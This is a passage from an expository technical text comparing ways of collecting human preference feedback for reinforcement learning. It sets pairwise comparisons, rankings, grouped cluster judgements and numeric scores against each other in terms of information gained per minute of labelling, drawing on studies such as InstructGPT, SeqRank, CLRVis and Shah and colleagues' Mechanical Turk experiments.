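Short video clips give the opposite result. If a labeller can watch and judge a pair in 3 seconds, and needs 18 seconds to rank four clips, pairs give 20 bits a minute and rankings give about 15. Ranking would give more bits a minute only if it took less than about 14 seconds.

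The difference comes from reading time, since ranking doesn't make each decision more informative. Sorting four items by comparing two at a time can take five comparisons, and the resulting order carries 4.6 bits of information, so each decision still yields about one bit. The labeller saves time by not having to read new texts for every comparison. Clips of one or two seconds take so little time to watch that ranking them saves hardly any.

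The same reasoning counts against picking only the best and worst when the texts are long. In the example, even a labeller who picked them instantly after four minutes of reading would provide 3.6 bits, or 0.90 bits a minute, slightly less than with the full ranking. In practice, the middle two items may be so close that their order is mostly noise, in which case leaving it out loses little.

Human errors lower all of these rates, but they don't necessarily lower the ratio between them. In the example with three items, errors cut the information in a ranking to 24% of its maximum and that in a pairwise comparison to 26%.

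Waiting for the next query can also matter. In a user study by Palan and colleagues, the software took about 45 seconds to generate each pairwise query, and several participants complained about the delay. With that delay before every query in the clips example, pairs would give only 1.25 bits a minute and rankings about 4.4, provided that four clips took no longer to prepare than two.

### Rankings in InstructGPT

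The best-known use of rankings was in training InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model would have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

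At first, they shuffled all the derived pairs together and treated each as a separate training example. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples instead of general patterns. An answer from a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could adjust to the same text eight times in one pass.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and use them for a single update, with this penalty:

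loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The sum runs over the pairs derived for the prompt, and σ is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve, so each term is the usual penalty for a pairwise comparison. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model predicted judgements outside its training data much better. The method also took less computation, because the network processed each of the nine answers once instead of once per pair.

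Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that otherwise the prompts with the most answers would dominate the training. But equal weight probably undervalues long rankings, because a ranking of nine answers can carry four times as much information as a ranking of four.

The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices, and 69.6% of the choices of labellers whose data it had not seen. By that standard the rankings worked well. But Ouyang and colleagues did not train a matching reward model on separately collected pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much time the rankings saved.

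### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry penalty. They could instead have fitted the reward model to the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically.

They assumed that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model and that an item's score is a weighted sum of known features. Given enough data, splitting rankings into pairs and fitting whole rankings then both find the correct weights. Splitting works because, under Plackett-Luce, any two items considered alone follow the Bradley-Terry model. But when there are many rankings, fitting them whole gives estimates that vary less around the true weights.

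Splitting a ranking into pairs loses efficiency because it treats linked pairs as separate evidence. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a completely reversed ranking incurs a penalty of 3.72 under Plackett-Luce. The three derived pairs incur penalties of 1.31, 1.31 and 2.13, for a total of 4.75, so splitting penalises the same answer more heavily.

Zhu and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both methods converged, but fitting the whole ranking gave smaller errors, and the gap was wider with nine items. The simulated labellers followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, which favours fitting the whole ranking because that method is built on the model. The theory is less clear for small samples, because the error bound they proved for whole rankings grows quickly with K. They think this is due to a loose proof rather than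 a real weakness in the method.

Later results are mixed. According to Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting the same rankings into pairs took less computing and performed better in experiments. But Xu and Kankanhalli proved that when preferences are nearly certain, small changes disturb the Plackett-Luce model less than the Bradley-Terry model.

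### Rankings from an AI labeller

Katkuri and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which a model made all the judgements instead of people. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, can interpret images, and it ranked pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the task was to completion. The study can therefore test whether rankings train a good reward model, but not whether they save human time.

The robot had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each of 182 training rounds, the AI labeller answered four queries, each either a pairwise comparison or a ranking of three, four or five pictures. The researchers fitted reward models both to the whole rankings and to the pairs derived from them. The table gives the trained robot's average success rate over five runs.

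| Four queries per round | Fitted to | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three | whole ranking | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of three | derived pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four | whole ranking | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four | derived pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five | whole ranking | 81% | 54% | 26% |
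| Rankings of five | derived pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

These averages are very uncertain, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. Derived pairs did better than whole rankings in six of the nine matched comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference, 26% against 7% for pressing the button with rankings of five, had a p-value of 0.045 before the correction and 0.405 after it.

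Longer rankings also show no sign of being reliably better, even though each ranking of five items gives ten derived pairs and each comparison gives one. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that in every task at least one length of ranking was competitive with the other methods. This is a weak claim, because it counts only the best of three ranking lengths in each task.

A smaller experiment tested whether one ranking could replace several comparisons. On the drawer task, the AI labeller ranked three pictures once per round instead of answering four pairwise queries. The success rate was 49% with rankings, 89% with pairwise comparisons and 92% with RL-VLM-F, an older method. RL-VLM-F also uses four pairs but calls the labeller twice for each, once to analyse the pictures and once to choose. Over a full run, rankings took 182 calls, pairwise comparisons 728 and RL-VLM-F 1,456.

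With only five runs, neither gap was statistically significant (p = 0.093 and 0.116), and success rates in individual runs with single rankings ranged from 0% to 85%. One would still expect a lower success rate from single rankings, because one ranking of three items carries at most 2.6 bits, while four separate comparisons can carry four. Katkuri and colleagues conclude that the single rankings were too erratic to replace the larger number of queries.

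### Building a ranking from pairs

Software can also build a ranking from pairwise comparisons, so the labeller never has to consider more than two items at once. Hwang, Lee and colleagues describe one such method, SeqRank, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They argue that people find it hard to remember several clips and put them all in order.

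SeqRank has the labeller compare each new clip with one they have already seen, either the previous clip (sequential comparison) or the best clip so far (root comparison). The software then adds every pair that follows by transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Root comparison gives about two pairs per answer in the long run, and it is easy to see why. If clips arrive in random order, the nth clip is the best so far with probability 1/n. In that case it beats all n − 1 earlier clips, and the software gains n − 1 pairs from one answer. Otherwise the software learns only that the new clip lost to the current best. The average is

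(1/n) × (n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 2 − 2/n pairs

which approaches two as n grows. Ten answers give about 16 pairs on average, and 100 answers give about 192. Sequential comparison gives only about 1.39 pairs per answer in the long run, because the software can infer extra pairs only when several clips in a row get steadily better or steadily worse.

More pairs do not mean more bits, though, because the labeller still gives a yes/no answer, and in root comparison that answer becomes easier to predict with each new clip. The tenth clip has only a 10% chance of being the new best, so even an error-free answer carries 0.47 bits. The benefit is again in viewing time. Ten root comparisons carry about 6.6 bits and involve 11 different clips, which is 0.60 bits per clip. Ten separate pairs carry up to 10 bits but involve 20 clips, which is at most 0.50 bits per clip.

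With long texts the difference would be larger, as long as the labeller remembers the text from the previous query. If the labeller takes 60 seconds to read each new text and 10 seconds to choose, a chain of comparisons could give up to 0.86 bits a minute, nearly as much as ranking four texts at once.

#### Results in simulation and with people

Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank on 11 simulated robotics tasks, with ten runs each, and gave every method the same number of answers. Across six manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or hammering a nail, the average success rate was 66% with separate pairs, 67% with sequential comparison and 82% with root comparison. Across five walking and running tasks, root comparison raised the average reward by 29%. Nearly two thirds of that improvement came from one task, controlling a four-legged walker, where results varied widely between runs.

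The gap between the two versions of SeqRank fits what Shah and colleagues found about the choice of pairs. Sequential comparison links the clips in a chain, the design in which errors add up fastest. Root comparison is closer to a star, because many clips are compared with the same one.

The researchers also recruited 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers per method, and the average reward was 48% higher with root comparison than with separate pairs. The other 30 gave 20 answers to fine-tune a robot that had already learned from simulated feedback, and SeqRank did better there too. Participants rated their satisfaction with separate pairs at 2.2 on a five-point scale, sequential comparison at 3.0 and root comparison at 3.9. They found it convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite so far. These results are better evidence than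 those from simulated feedback, although five people is a small group and the study measured effort by the number of answers rather than the time they took.

#### What a wrong answer does

SeqRank's rules assume that the labeller is always right, as the simulated labeller in the experiments was. A mistake can do more damage here than in separate pairs. Suppose the labeller has seen ten clips and wrongly prefers an eleventh, which should rank sixth, to the best of them. The software then records the eleventh clip as better than all ten, so one wrong answer produces five wrong pairs.

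The error also affects later comparisons. The next clip has to beat only the mediocre newcomer. If it does, the software records it as better than every earlier clip, including the true best one, even though the labeller never compared the two. The procedure never rechecks the earlier answer.

How often this happens depends on the kind of mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers mostly confuse items of similar quality, and if the newcomer had really been second best, only one of the ten pairs would have been wrong. Lapses of attention, such as the 10% of answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed to be random, are more harmful because they can also affect easy pairs. The gains in the human study suggest that such errors did not cancel out the benefit, at least for up to 200 answers. Asking again whenever a clip is about to become the new best would guard against these errors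 with few extra questions, since this happens only about four times in 100 clips.

#### Sorting by insertion

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a complete ranking of clips. The labeller compares each new clip with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the software finds the new clip's place. If the labeller calls two clips equal, they share a place.

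Each question roughly halves the remaining possibilities, so the answers stay hard to predict and carry close to one bit each if the labeller is accurate. Sorting 100 clips takes at most 573 answers and gives up to 4,950 pairs, or nearly nine pairs per answer. This is more than four times as many as with root comparison.

Insertion is also sensitive to errors. A wrong answer to the first question puts the clip in the wrong half of the list, and later questions only search that half. One variant builds several shorter lists, each with a limited number of answers, which should also limit how many pairs one misplaced clip can spoil.

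### How long a list should be

In theory, labellers give more information per minute when they rank longer lists. This example again assumes that each text takes 60 seconds to read, and that each comparison the labeller makes mentally while sorting takes 12 seconds. Sorting nine texts can take 19 comparisons, which means 540 seconds of reading and 228 seconds of sorting. The ranking gives up to 18.5 bits, or 1.44 bits a minute, compared with 0.92 for a list of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) likewise finds that a system needs fewer answers to learn a ranking when each answer covers more items, although counting answers leaves out the extra time each one takes.

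The calculation assumes that the ninth text is as easy to place as the second. A labeller who has read nine texts may have forgotten the first and have to reread it or guess. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to short lists for this reason, citing psychological research on how much people can hold in mind and a recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded that limit.

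Longer rankings also contain more errors. If neighbouring items are one point apart, the Plackett-Luce model gives a 49% chance of a perfect order for three items, 31% for four and 3% for nine. Most of these errors are swaps between neighbours, which do little harm. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement over similar outputs, even among labellers who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent. Answers sampled from one policy are often similar, so a labeller who ranks nine of them may spend much of the time putting answers in an order that another labeller would reverse. Allowing ties would save some of that time.

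## Judging whole groups of similar items

A grouped judgement extends the idea of a tie to a whole set of similar items. The labeller treats the items as about equally good and compares the set with other sets, so a single answer can cover dozens of items. Someone has to form the sets first, though, and an item in the wrong set gets the wrong label.

Researchers have developed this format using simulated robots, whose behaviour people can judge from a picture or a very short clip. Labellers rank several groups of pictures in CLRVis, a system by Zhang and colleagues, and compare two groups of video clips in interactive groupwise comparison, by Kompatscher and colleagues.

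### Drawing clusters on a map

The items in CLRVis are single states of a robot, each shown as a still image. One round of feedback goes like this:

1. The current policy controls the robot for a while, and the software collects 2,000 of the resulting states.
2. A neural network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers, in such a way that similar images get similar numbers. Once the labeller has given some feedback, the software adds numbers from inside the reward model, which bring together states that the reward model rates alike.
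3. A technique called t-SNE reduces these long lists to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. The result is a map on which every state is a dot.
4. The labeller moves the mouse over the dots to see the images, and draws loops around clusters of states that look about equally good.
5. The labeller types in the order of the clusters, from worst to best.
6. The software turns the order into derived pairs. If cluster A ranks above cluster B, every state in A beats every state in B.
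7. The software refits the reward model to these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty and trains the policy further.

The labeller decides how fine the clusters should be. Zhang and colleagues imagine a map for a self-driving car, with one region for bendy roads. The labeller might zoom in and find one cluster where the car keeps to its lane and another where it swerves into the other lane.

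They also tried two simpler kinds of answer, but people found it difficult to give each cluster an average score, and comparing clusters two at a time worked less well than ranking them.

The map gets easier to use as training goes on. In one task, states of similar quality lay closer together after four and eight rounds of feedback than at the start, because the reward model had improved. But if the reward model wrongly gives two kinds of state similar ratings, the map will place them close together, and a hurried labeller may then put them in the same cluster and confirm the mistake. The image embedding offers some protection because it doesn't depend on the reward model.

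### What the labeller adds to the map

Suppose the labeller ranks four clusters of 20 states each. The clusters form six pairs, and each gives 20 × 20 = 400 derived pairs of states, for a total of 2,400. Comparing that many pairs one at a time, at three seconds each, would take two hours.

The 2,400 pairs contain much less information than their number suggests, because they all follow from placing 80 states in four ordered classes. Each placement picks one of four options, so it carries at most two bits. The 80 placements together carry at most 160 bits, or about 0.07 bits per derived pair.

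Even 160 bits overstates the labeller's contribution, because the embedding has already grouped some of the states. If the map shows four tight clusters and the labeller circles them, the labeller has contributed only the order of the clusters. Four clusters have 24 possible orders, which is 4.6 bits, the same as a ranking of four single items. The rest comes from the assumption, built into the software, that states with similar embeddings are about equally good.

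The labeller adds more information by grouping states differently from the map. For example, picking out the one state in a cluster of 20 that doesn't belong can add 4.3 bits. But the labeller has to look at the images to find it, and one who checks only five dots in each cluster is assuming that the other 15 belong there.

### How much time CLRVis saved

Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis on three simulated robots. Reacher, a robot arm, had to move as close as possible to a fixed dot. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to stand on its head, and Swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe shape. The researchers hid each task's true score from the learning system and ran each test five times with different random seeds.

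In most of the experiments, a program did the labelling. It divided the map into clusters and discarded those that were too small or too varied. It then chose clusters spaced evenly from worst to best by true score, and ranked them by their true averages. The clusters were therefore always in the right order, but some of the states inside them were ranked too high or too low.

The baseline was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that compared two single states at a time. Its answers came from the true score and contained no errors. The researchers counted each answer as three seconds and each round of CLRVis as the average time a real person took. They then measured how long each method took to reach the best result that pairwise comparisons achieved.

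| Task | Pairwise comparison | CLRVis | Ratio | Time per pair at which the methods would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3,345 seconds | 1,330 seconds | 2.5 | 1.2 seconds |
| HalfCheetah | 12,489 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 6.9 | 0.4 seconds |

The last column divides the CLRVis time by the number of pairwise answers, which gives the time per answer at which the two methods would tie. This matters because the three-second figure came from video clips, and people may judge two still images faster. A quick labeller might come close to a tie on Reacher. A tie is hard to imagine on HalfCheetah, where each answer would have to take 0.4 seconds, barely enough time to see two pictures. Both methods solved Swimmer so quickly that the researchers didn't run a longer comparison.

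Given enough time, pairwise comparisons came close to matching CLRVis but never overtook it. The researchers had expected them to catch up eventually and perhaps overtake it, because the clusters contained mislabelled states and the pairs did not. The mislabelled states did little harm, at least on these tasks.

A real person also used CLRVis for three runs each on Reacher and Swimmer. The person's results were similar to the program's on Reacher and better on Swimmer, where one of the program's five runs had gone badly. Zhang and colleagues left out HalfCheetah because it would have taken too much human time, so the sevenfold saving on that task was measured only with the program.

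The claim that CLRVis saves time still depends on simulation. The runs on Reacher and Swimmer tested whether the program was a realistic stand-in for a person, and didn't include people making pairwise comparisons. Kompatscher and colleagues describe the way CLRVis derives its pairs as "not evaluated by real users", which is a little too strong given those runs.

With CLRVis, the simulated robot can also need more practice to reach a given score. This extra practice matters little in simulation, where computing is cheap, but a physical robot practises slowly and its parts wear out.

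### Comparing two groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues used one-second clips because a still image can't show whether a robot is moving forward or completing a backflip. Their software uses dynamic time warping to measure how much two clips differ. This method lines up similar movements even if one is faster than the other. It then builds a tree by joining the most similar clips into small groups, and those into larger ones, until all the clips are connected.

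The labeller sees the tree as a ring-shaped chart. Clicking a segment selects every clip in that branch, so a group can be as narrow or broad as the labeller likes. Two selected groups appear side by side, and the labeller says which is closer to the wanted behaviour. Before answering, the labeller can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group.

Kompatscher and colleagues chose the tree over a t-SNE map after finding that, over ten runs, the true reward varied significantly less within the tree's groups than within the map's. The tree also saves the labeller from drawing the groups by hand.

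#### Suggested groups

Labellers can choose the groups themselves or accept a suggestion. The suggestions use disagreement between three reward models, as in Christiano and colleagues' method for choosing pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues score each possible pair of groups as

score = v_between / (r × v_within)

where v_between is the average disagreement about clips from different groups, v_within is the average disagreement about clips in the same group, and r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. If v_between is 0.6 and v_within is 0.2, two groups of equal size score 3. If one is twice as large as the other, they score 1.5. The highest scores go to evenly sized groups that the models rate consistently inside but can't agree how to order.

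Grey lines on the chart show the suggestions, and coloured lines show the comparisons the labeller has already made. The chart leaves out the reward model's scores so they don't influence the labeller.

#### Fewer derived pairs

When a person compares a group of m clips with a group of n clips, the answer implies m × n pairwise comparisons. CLRVis uses all of them, but Kompatscher and colleagues sample only as many as there are clips in the larger group, with every clip appearing at least once. For groups of eight and five clips, they use eight comparisons instead of 40.

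They made this change because policies trained on all the pairs often got stuck in local optima, where every small change makes the behaviour worse even though a very different one would be better. One likely reason is repetition, since with all 40 pairs each clip in the smaller group appears eight times, always with the same result. InstructGPT's developers had a similar problem when they treated every pair from a ranking as separate evidence.

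Zhang and colleagues also ran into local optima, but suspected the cause was that the states on their map were too similar. They therefore let the current policy start each episode and had a random policy take over partway through, which produced more varied states. The two explanations are compatible, since repeating a few judgements many times is most harmful when the items are also very similar.

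People can use this format to teach behaviours that have no score. Kompatscher and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do a double backflip with 1,032 derived pairs, which took 34 minutes to collect. They taught another robot to do the splits with 616 derived pairs in 40 minutes. Teaching single backflips in 2017 took 900 separate answers and less than an hour, but differences in the training software make a direct comparison unreliable.

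### Do the groups help, or the choice of what to compare?

To test the method more systematically, Kompatscher and colleagues wrote three simulated labellers and ran each five times on six tasks. The software selected the clips for the first two labellers, one of which compared pairs and the other groups of up to eight. The third imitated a person exploring the chart, and chose groups that covered the range from very bad to very good behaviour.

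All three made random errors. The labellers that judged groups went by the average reward of each group, and skipped a comparison if the rewards in the two groups overlapped too much. With a budget of 400 comparisons, the trained policies earned these average rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Pairs | Groups selected by software | Groups found by exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
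| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Exploring beat pairwise comparison on every task. The reward was about 1% higher on MountainCar and GridWorld, but more than six times as high on Walker. Results also varied between runs. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation with exploring was 1,583, which is larger than the average reward.

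Exploring raised the final reward by 69.3% compared with pairs (p = 0.009). To combine tasks with such different reward scales, Kompatscher and colleagues normalised the rewards so that the middle half of the results fell between 0 and 1. On that scale, groups selected by software scored 41.3% higher than pairs, and exploring scored 28.0% higher than those groups, but neither difference was statistically significant.

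The three percentages add up (41.3 + 28.0 = 69.3). Successive percentage increases would multiply, so these figures appear to be distances on the normalised scale. The 69% therefore probably doesn't mean that the policy earns 69% more reward on a typical task.

#### The same number of derived pairs

The groups also produced more training data. Pairwise comparison yielded 400 pairs on average, exploring 690 and the groups selected by software 1,209. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with the same number of pairs for each method. The average normalised rewards were:

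- 0.920 for groups found by exploring;
- 0.582 for pairwise comparison;
- −0.003 for groups selected by software.

The groups selected by software did significantly worse than ordinary pairs (p = 0.035). Kompatscher and colleagues call this test unrealistic because the main advantage of groups is that they produce more pairs in the same time. It is still the best evidence here on how useful a derived pair is. Each comparison produced about three derived pairs, so 400 derived pairs represent only around 130 separate answers. It makes sense that they gave the reward model less information than 400 separate answers did.

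Groups found by exploring did much better than those selected by software (p = 0.0008), but their lead over pairwise comparison was not significant (p = 0.078). The simulated explorer also had an advantage because it picked its groups by their true average reward, which a real person has to estimate by watching clips.

None of the simulated labellers explored the chart and then compared single clips, so it is unclear whether exploring worked well because of the groups or because the labeller chose what to compare. If the choice matters more, letting people pick their own pairs might provide much of the benefit without the risk of mislabelling whole groups.

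### Ten experts with 21 minutes each

Kompatscher and colleagues also tested their interface with ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. Each person trained the one-legged robot twice, once with pairwise comparison and once with groups. They gave 21 minutes of feedback with each interface, in seven three-minute rounds, and the software took about two minutes to retrain the models after each round.

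Participants used the interfaces in different orders. They all had 30 minutes of training beforehand, and the researchers asked them to follow the software's suggestions two thirds of the time when comparing groups.

| Average per person | Pairwise comparison | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in 21 minutes | 204 | 381 |
| Share of pairs that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| True reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

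The experts gave 86.7% more pairs with groups than without, and the number rose for nine of the ten. The increase was 71.2% in Kompatscher's earlier master's thesis on the method, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

These figures count derived pairs, so they overstate how much more information the experts gave the system. If each group comparison gave four pairs, the 381 pairs came from about 95 answers, which could carry at most 95 bits, plus whatever the experts added by editing the groups. 204 separate comparisons with 12.8% errors carry up to 91 bits, by the formula for noisy yes/no answers. On that assumption, the two interfaces collected about the same amount of information from the answers themselves, and any further advantage came from the clustering and the choice of groups.

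The policies trained with groups earned 61% more reward on average. Seven of the ten experts got a better policy with groups, and the four best policies were all trained that way. But with only ten experts, the difference was not statistically significant. Some experts gave more pairs with groups and still trained a worse policy than they did with ordinary pairs.

The participants rated groups as more efficient and more useful, but found pairwise comparison easier. The expert who trained the best policy called the group interface "more cognitively demanding". In a 2018 user study by Zintgraf and colleagues, clustering was the format people liked least. Over a full working day, a tiring format could lose some of its advantage, but a 21-minute session is too short to test this.

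#### Why the error rate fell only slightly

In theory, judging clips in groups should greatly reduce errors. If each group has four clips and the labeller's mistakes are independent, averaging halves the noise. If the noise is also bell-shaped, an error rate of 12.8% on single clips would fall to about 1%.

The experts' error rate fell only to 10.8%. They may not have watched every clip with equal care, and some of the groups they chose may have been close in quality. A derived pair can also be wrong even when the answer about the groups is right, because a group that is better on average may contain a poor clip that is paired with a better one from the losing group.

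Kompatscher and colleagues observed a lower error rate than that of ordinary pairs, although they had considered that outliers might raise it. They say more research is needed to find out when errors fall and whether they sometimes rise.

### How a mixed cluster misleads the reward model

Suppose that a labeller ranks one cluster of 20 states above another of the same size, but one state in the better cluster is actually worse than everything in the other. If the software uses all 400 pairs derived from this ranking, 20 of them are wrong. That is only 5% of the pairs, but all 20 errors concern the same state, which is wrongly preferred in every comparison.

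Separate answers would almost never produce this result. If a labeller compared the bad state with 20 better ones and made independent errors 10% of the time, the bad state would win all 20 comparisons with a probability of one in 10²⁰. The Bradley-Terry penalty treats the derived pairs as if they were separate answers, so the reward model is trained as if there were overwhelming evidence that the bad state is good.

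Sampling fewer pairs limits the damage. With 20 pairs instead of 400, one pair is wrong. The error rate is still 5%, but the reward model is trained on the mistake only once, and later answers can correct it more easily. Letting the labeller remove outliers also helps, if the labeller notices them.

Errors of this kind become more likely when the embedding leaves out something the labeller cares about. A robot balancing on its head and a robot falling through the same position can look identical in a still image. If the labeller wants balance, more careful clustering won't separate the two. Video clips would show the difference, but the software might still group them together if the movements are mostly alike.

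Bernard and colleagues, whom both teams cite, found a similar dependence in ordinary data labelling. People who chose what to label from a visual display could do better than software that chose for them, if the display separated the different kinds of data well. The display was especially helpful at the start, when a model has learned too little to choose useful items to label.

How similar the items in a cluster should be is also a trade-off. If they are nearly identical, one label can safely be applied to all of them, but the extra labels add little because the reward model would have scored the items alike without them. A more varied cluster could improve the reward model more, but is more likely to contain items that deserve a different label.

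### Would it work for text?

No published study appears to have tested grouped judgements on text. Reading time is the obvious difficulty. A person can take in a screen of robot positions at a glance, but two groups of eight 400-word answers would take about 27 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. A labeller who read only one answer from each group would finish in under four minutes, but would be making an ordinary pairwise comparison and applying the result to 14 unread answers.

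Similar wording is also a poor sign of similar quality. Two medical answers may differ only in the dose they recommend, and an embedding could easily place them close together. The labeller would have to read both closely to notice the difference, which removes the reason for grouping them.

Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would work for language models, where two behaviours can differ in thousands of dimensions. Even for simulated robots, they advise sampling fewer than 200 behaviours per round and using attentive, well-trained labellers.

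Researchers do cluster text answers, but to choose which ones to compare rather than to label whole groups. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, collects 65 answers to each prompt from different language models. Comparing them all would take 2,080 pairs, so the software sorts the answers into five clusters and keeps one from each, which leaves ten pairs. It discards the other 60 answers instead of giving them their representative's label, so a badly formed cluster may remove a useful answer from the dataset but doesn't create a false label.

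*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, also uses clustering to get a more varied selection. Each model wrote 50 answers per question, many of them repetitive, and the researchers divided the answers to each question into 15 groups. People then rated single answers from 1 to 5 and compared pairs. Grouped judgements may have a modest use when near-copies need labels, since a labeller could save time by judging one answer and applying the result to the others.

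Three of the researchers behind interactive groupwise comparison took a different approach for text. Long or unfamiliar passages are hard to compare, so the interface in *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into separate claims. The labeller then judges smaller pieces of text instead of larger groups.

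## Scores, approvals and strength of preference

When labellers give scores, they judge each item on its own, for example by giving an answer 5 out of 7. The reward model can learn from these scores by regression. It predicts a score for each item, and the penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the labeller's score. If it predicts 3.5 for an answer that got a 5, the penalty is 2.25.

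Scoring is attractive because the labeller has to read so little. Scoring ten texts takes ten readings and puts them all in order, apart from ties, which gives up to 45 derived pairs. Comparing those 45 pairs separately would take 90 readings. A score on a seven-point scale gives at most 2.8 bits, or 2.4 bits a minute if a text takes 60 seconds to read and 10 to score. With the same reading time, ranking four texts gave at most 0.92 bits a minute and pairwise comparison 0.46. Scores also show whether an answer is any good, while the winner of a comparison may only be the better of two poor answers.

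These figures are calculated as if a 5 always meant the same thing, but standards differ between labellers and change over time. Suppose strictness varies between labellers with a standard deviation of one point, and two labellers score different items whose true quality differs by one point. The better item then gets the lower score 24% of the time, even if neither labeller makes any other mistake.

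The problem disappears if one labeller scores both items, and developers can reduce it by subtracting each labeller's average from their scores. But this correction assumes that all the labellers saw equally good items, and it doesn't help much with someone whose standards change halfway through a session.

### Why scores need not carry more information

One argument holds that scoring must be at least as informative as comparing. Anyone who has two scores can see which is higher, so the scores seem to contain both the comparison and the size of the gap. The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information to it, so comparisons computed from scores can never give better estimates than the scores themselves.

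The theorem is correct, but Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argue that it doesn't settle which method is better. It covers comparisons that software computes from scores. A person who compares two items directly doesn't score each one first, so the direct comparison has its own noise, which may be lower. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, a comparison computed from two scores combines both errors and puts items one point apart in the wrong order 24% of the time. A direct comparison whose error had a standard deviation of one point would be wrong only 16% of the time.

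### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

To test whether scores or pairwise comparisons are noisier, Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers paid 20 cents apiece. They randomly assigned each worker to either score the items or compare them in pairs. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

The table uses the revised error rates and median times from the 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues. Search results and taglines have no right answer, so for those two tasks the error rate is how often workers disagreed.

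| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Whole task, comparing | Whole task, scoring | Per comparison | Per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s | – | – |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 6.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s | 10.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s | 13.2 s | 13.4 s |
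| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s | 10.5 s | 9.3 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s | 79.0 s | 65.6 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s | 50.2 s | 34.2 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on six of the seven tasks, though on four of those the gap was only two to four percentage points. Some figures differed substantially between the two papers. In the 2014 paper, scorers got 46% of the city distances wrong, compared with 20% in the other, and comparing did slightly better than scoring on the taglines.

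Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is also faster, which is true of the whole task but not of each answer. I calculated the last two columns by dividing the median times by the number of answers per worker. I inferred that number from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), which lists 225 direct comparisons of the ten photographs and 275 derived from scores. These numbers fit if 45 workers each compared five pairs and 55 workers each scored ten photographs. The other tasks on the list, which omits the circles, follow the same pattern, so people who compared gave half as many answers as people who scored. One comparison took about as long as one score, except for the taglines, where it took about 50% longer.

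Both groups looked at the same material, and those who compared took 44% to 73% as long as those who scored. But they also produced less information, because ten scores put all ten photographs in order, while five separate pairs don't show how photographs in different pairs compare.

Rastogi and colleagues used the data to test whether direct comparisons follow the same pattern as comparisons derived from scores. The patterns differed significantly across six tasks combined (p = 0.003). Individually, only the age task showed a significant difference (p = 0.001), and the other p-values ranged from 0.083 for taglines to 0.75 for distances. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the format matters more when a task is subjective. The results are weak evidence for this, since the age task has correct answers.

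#### Combining five workers

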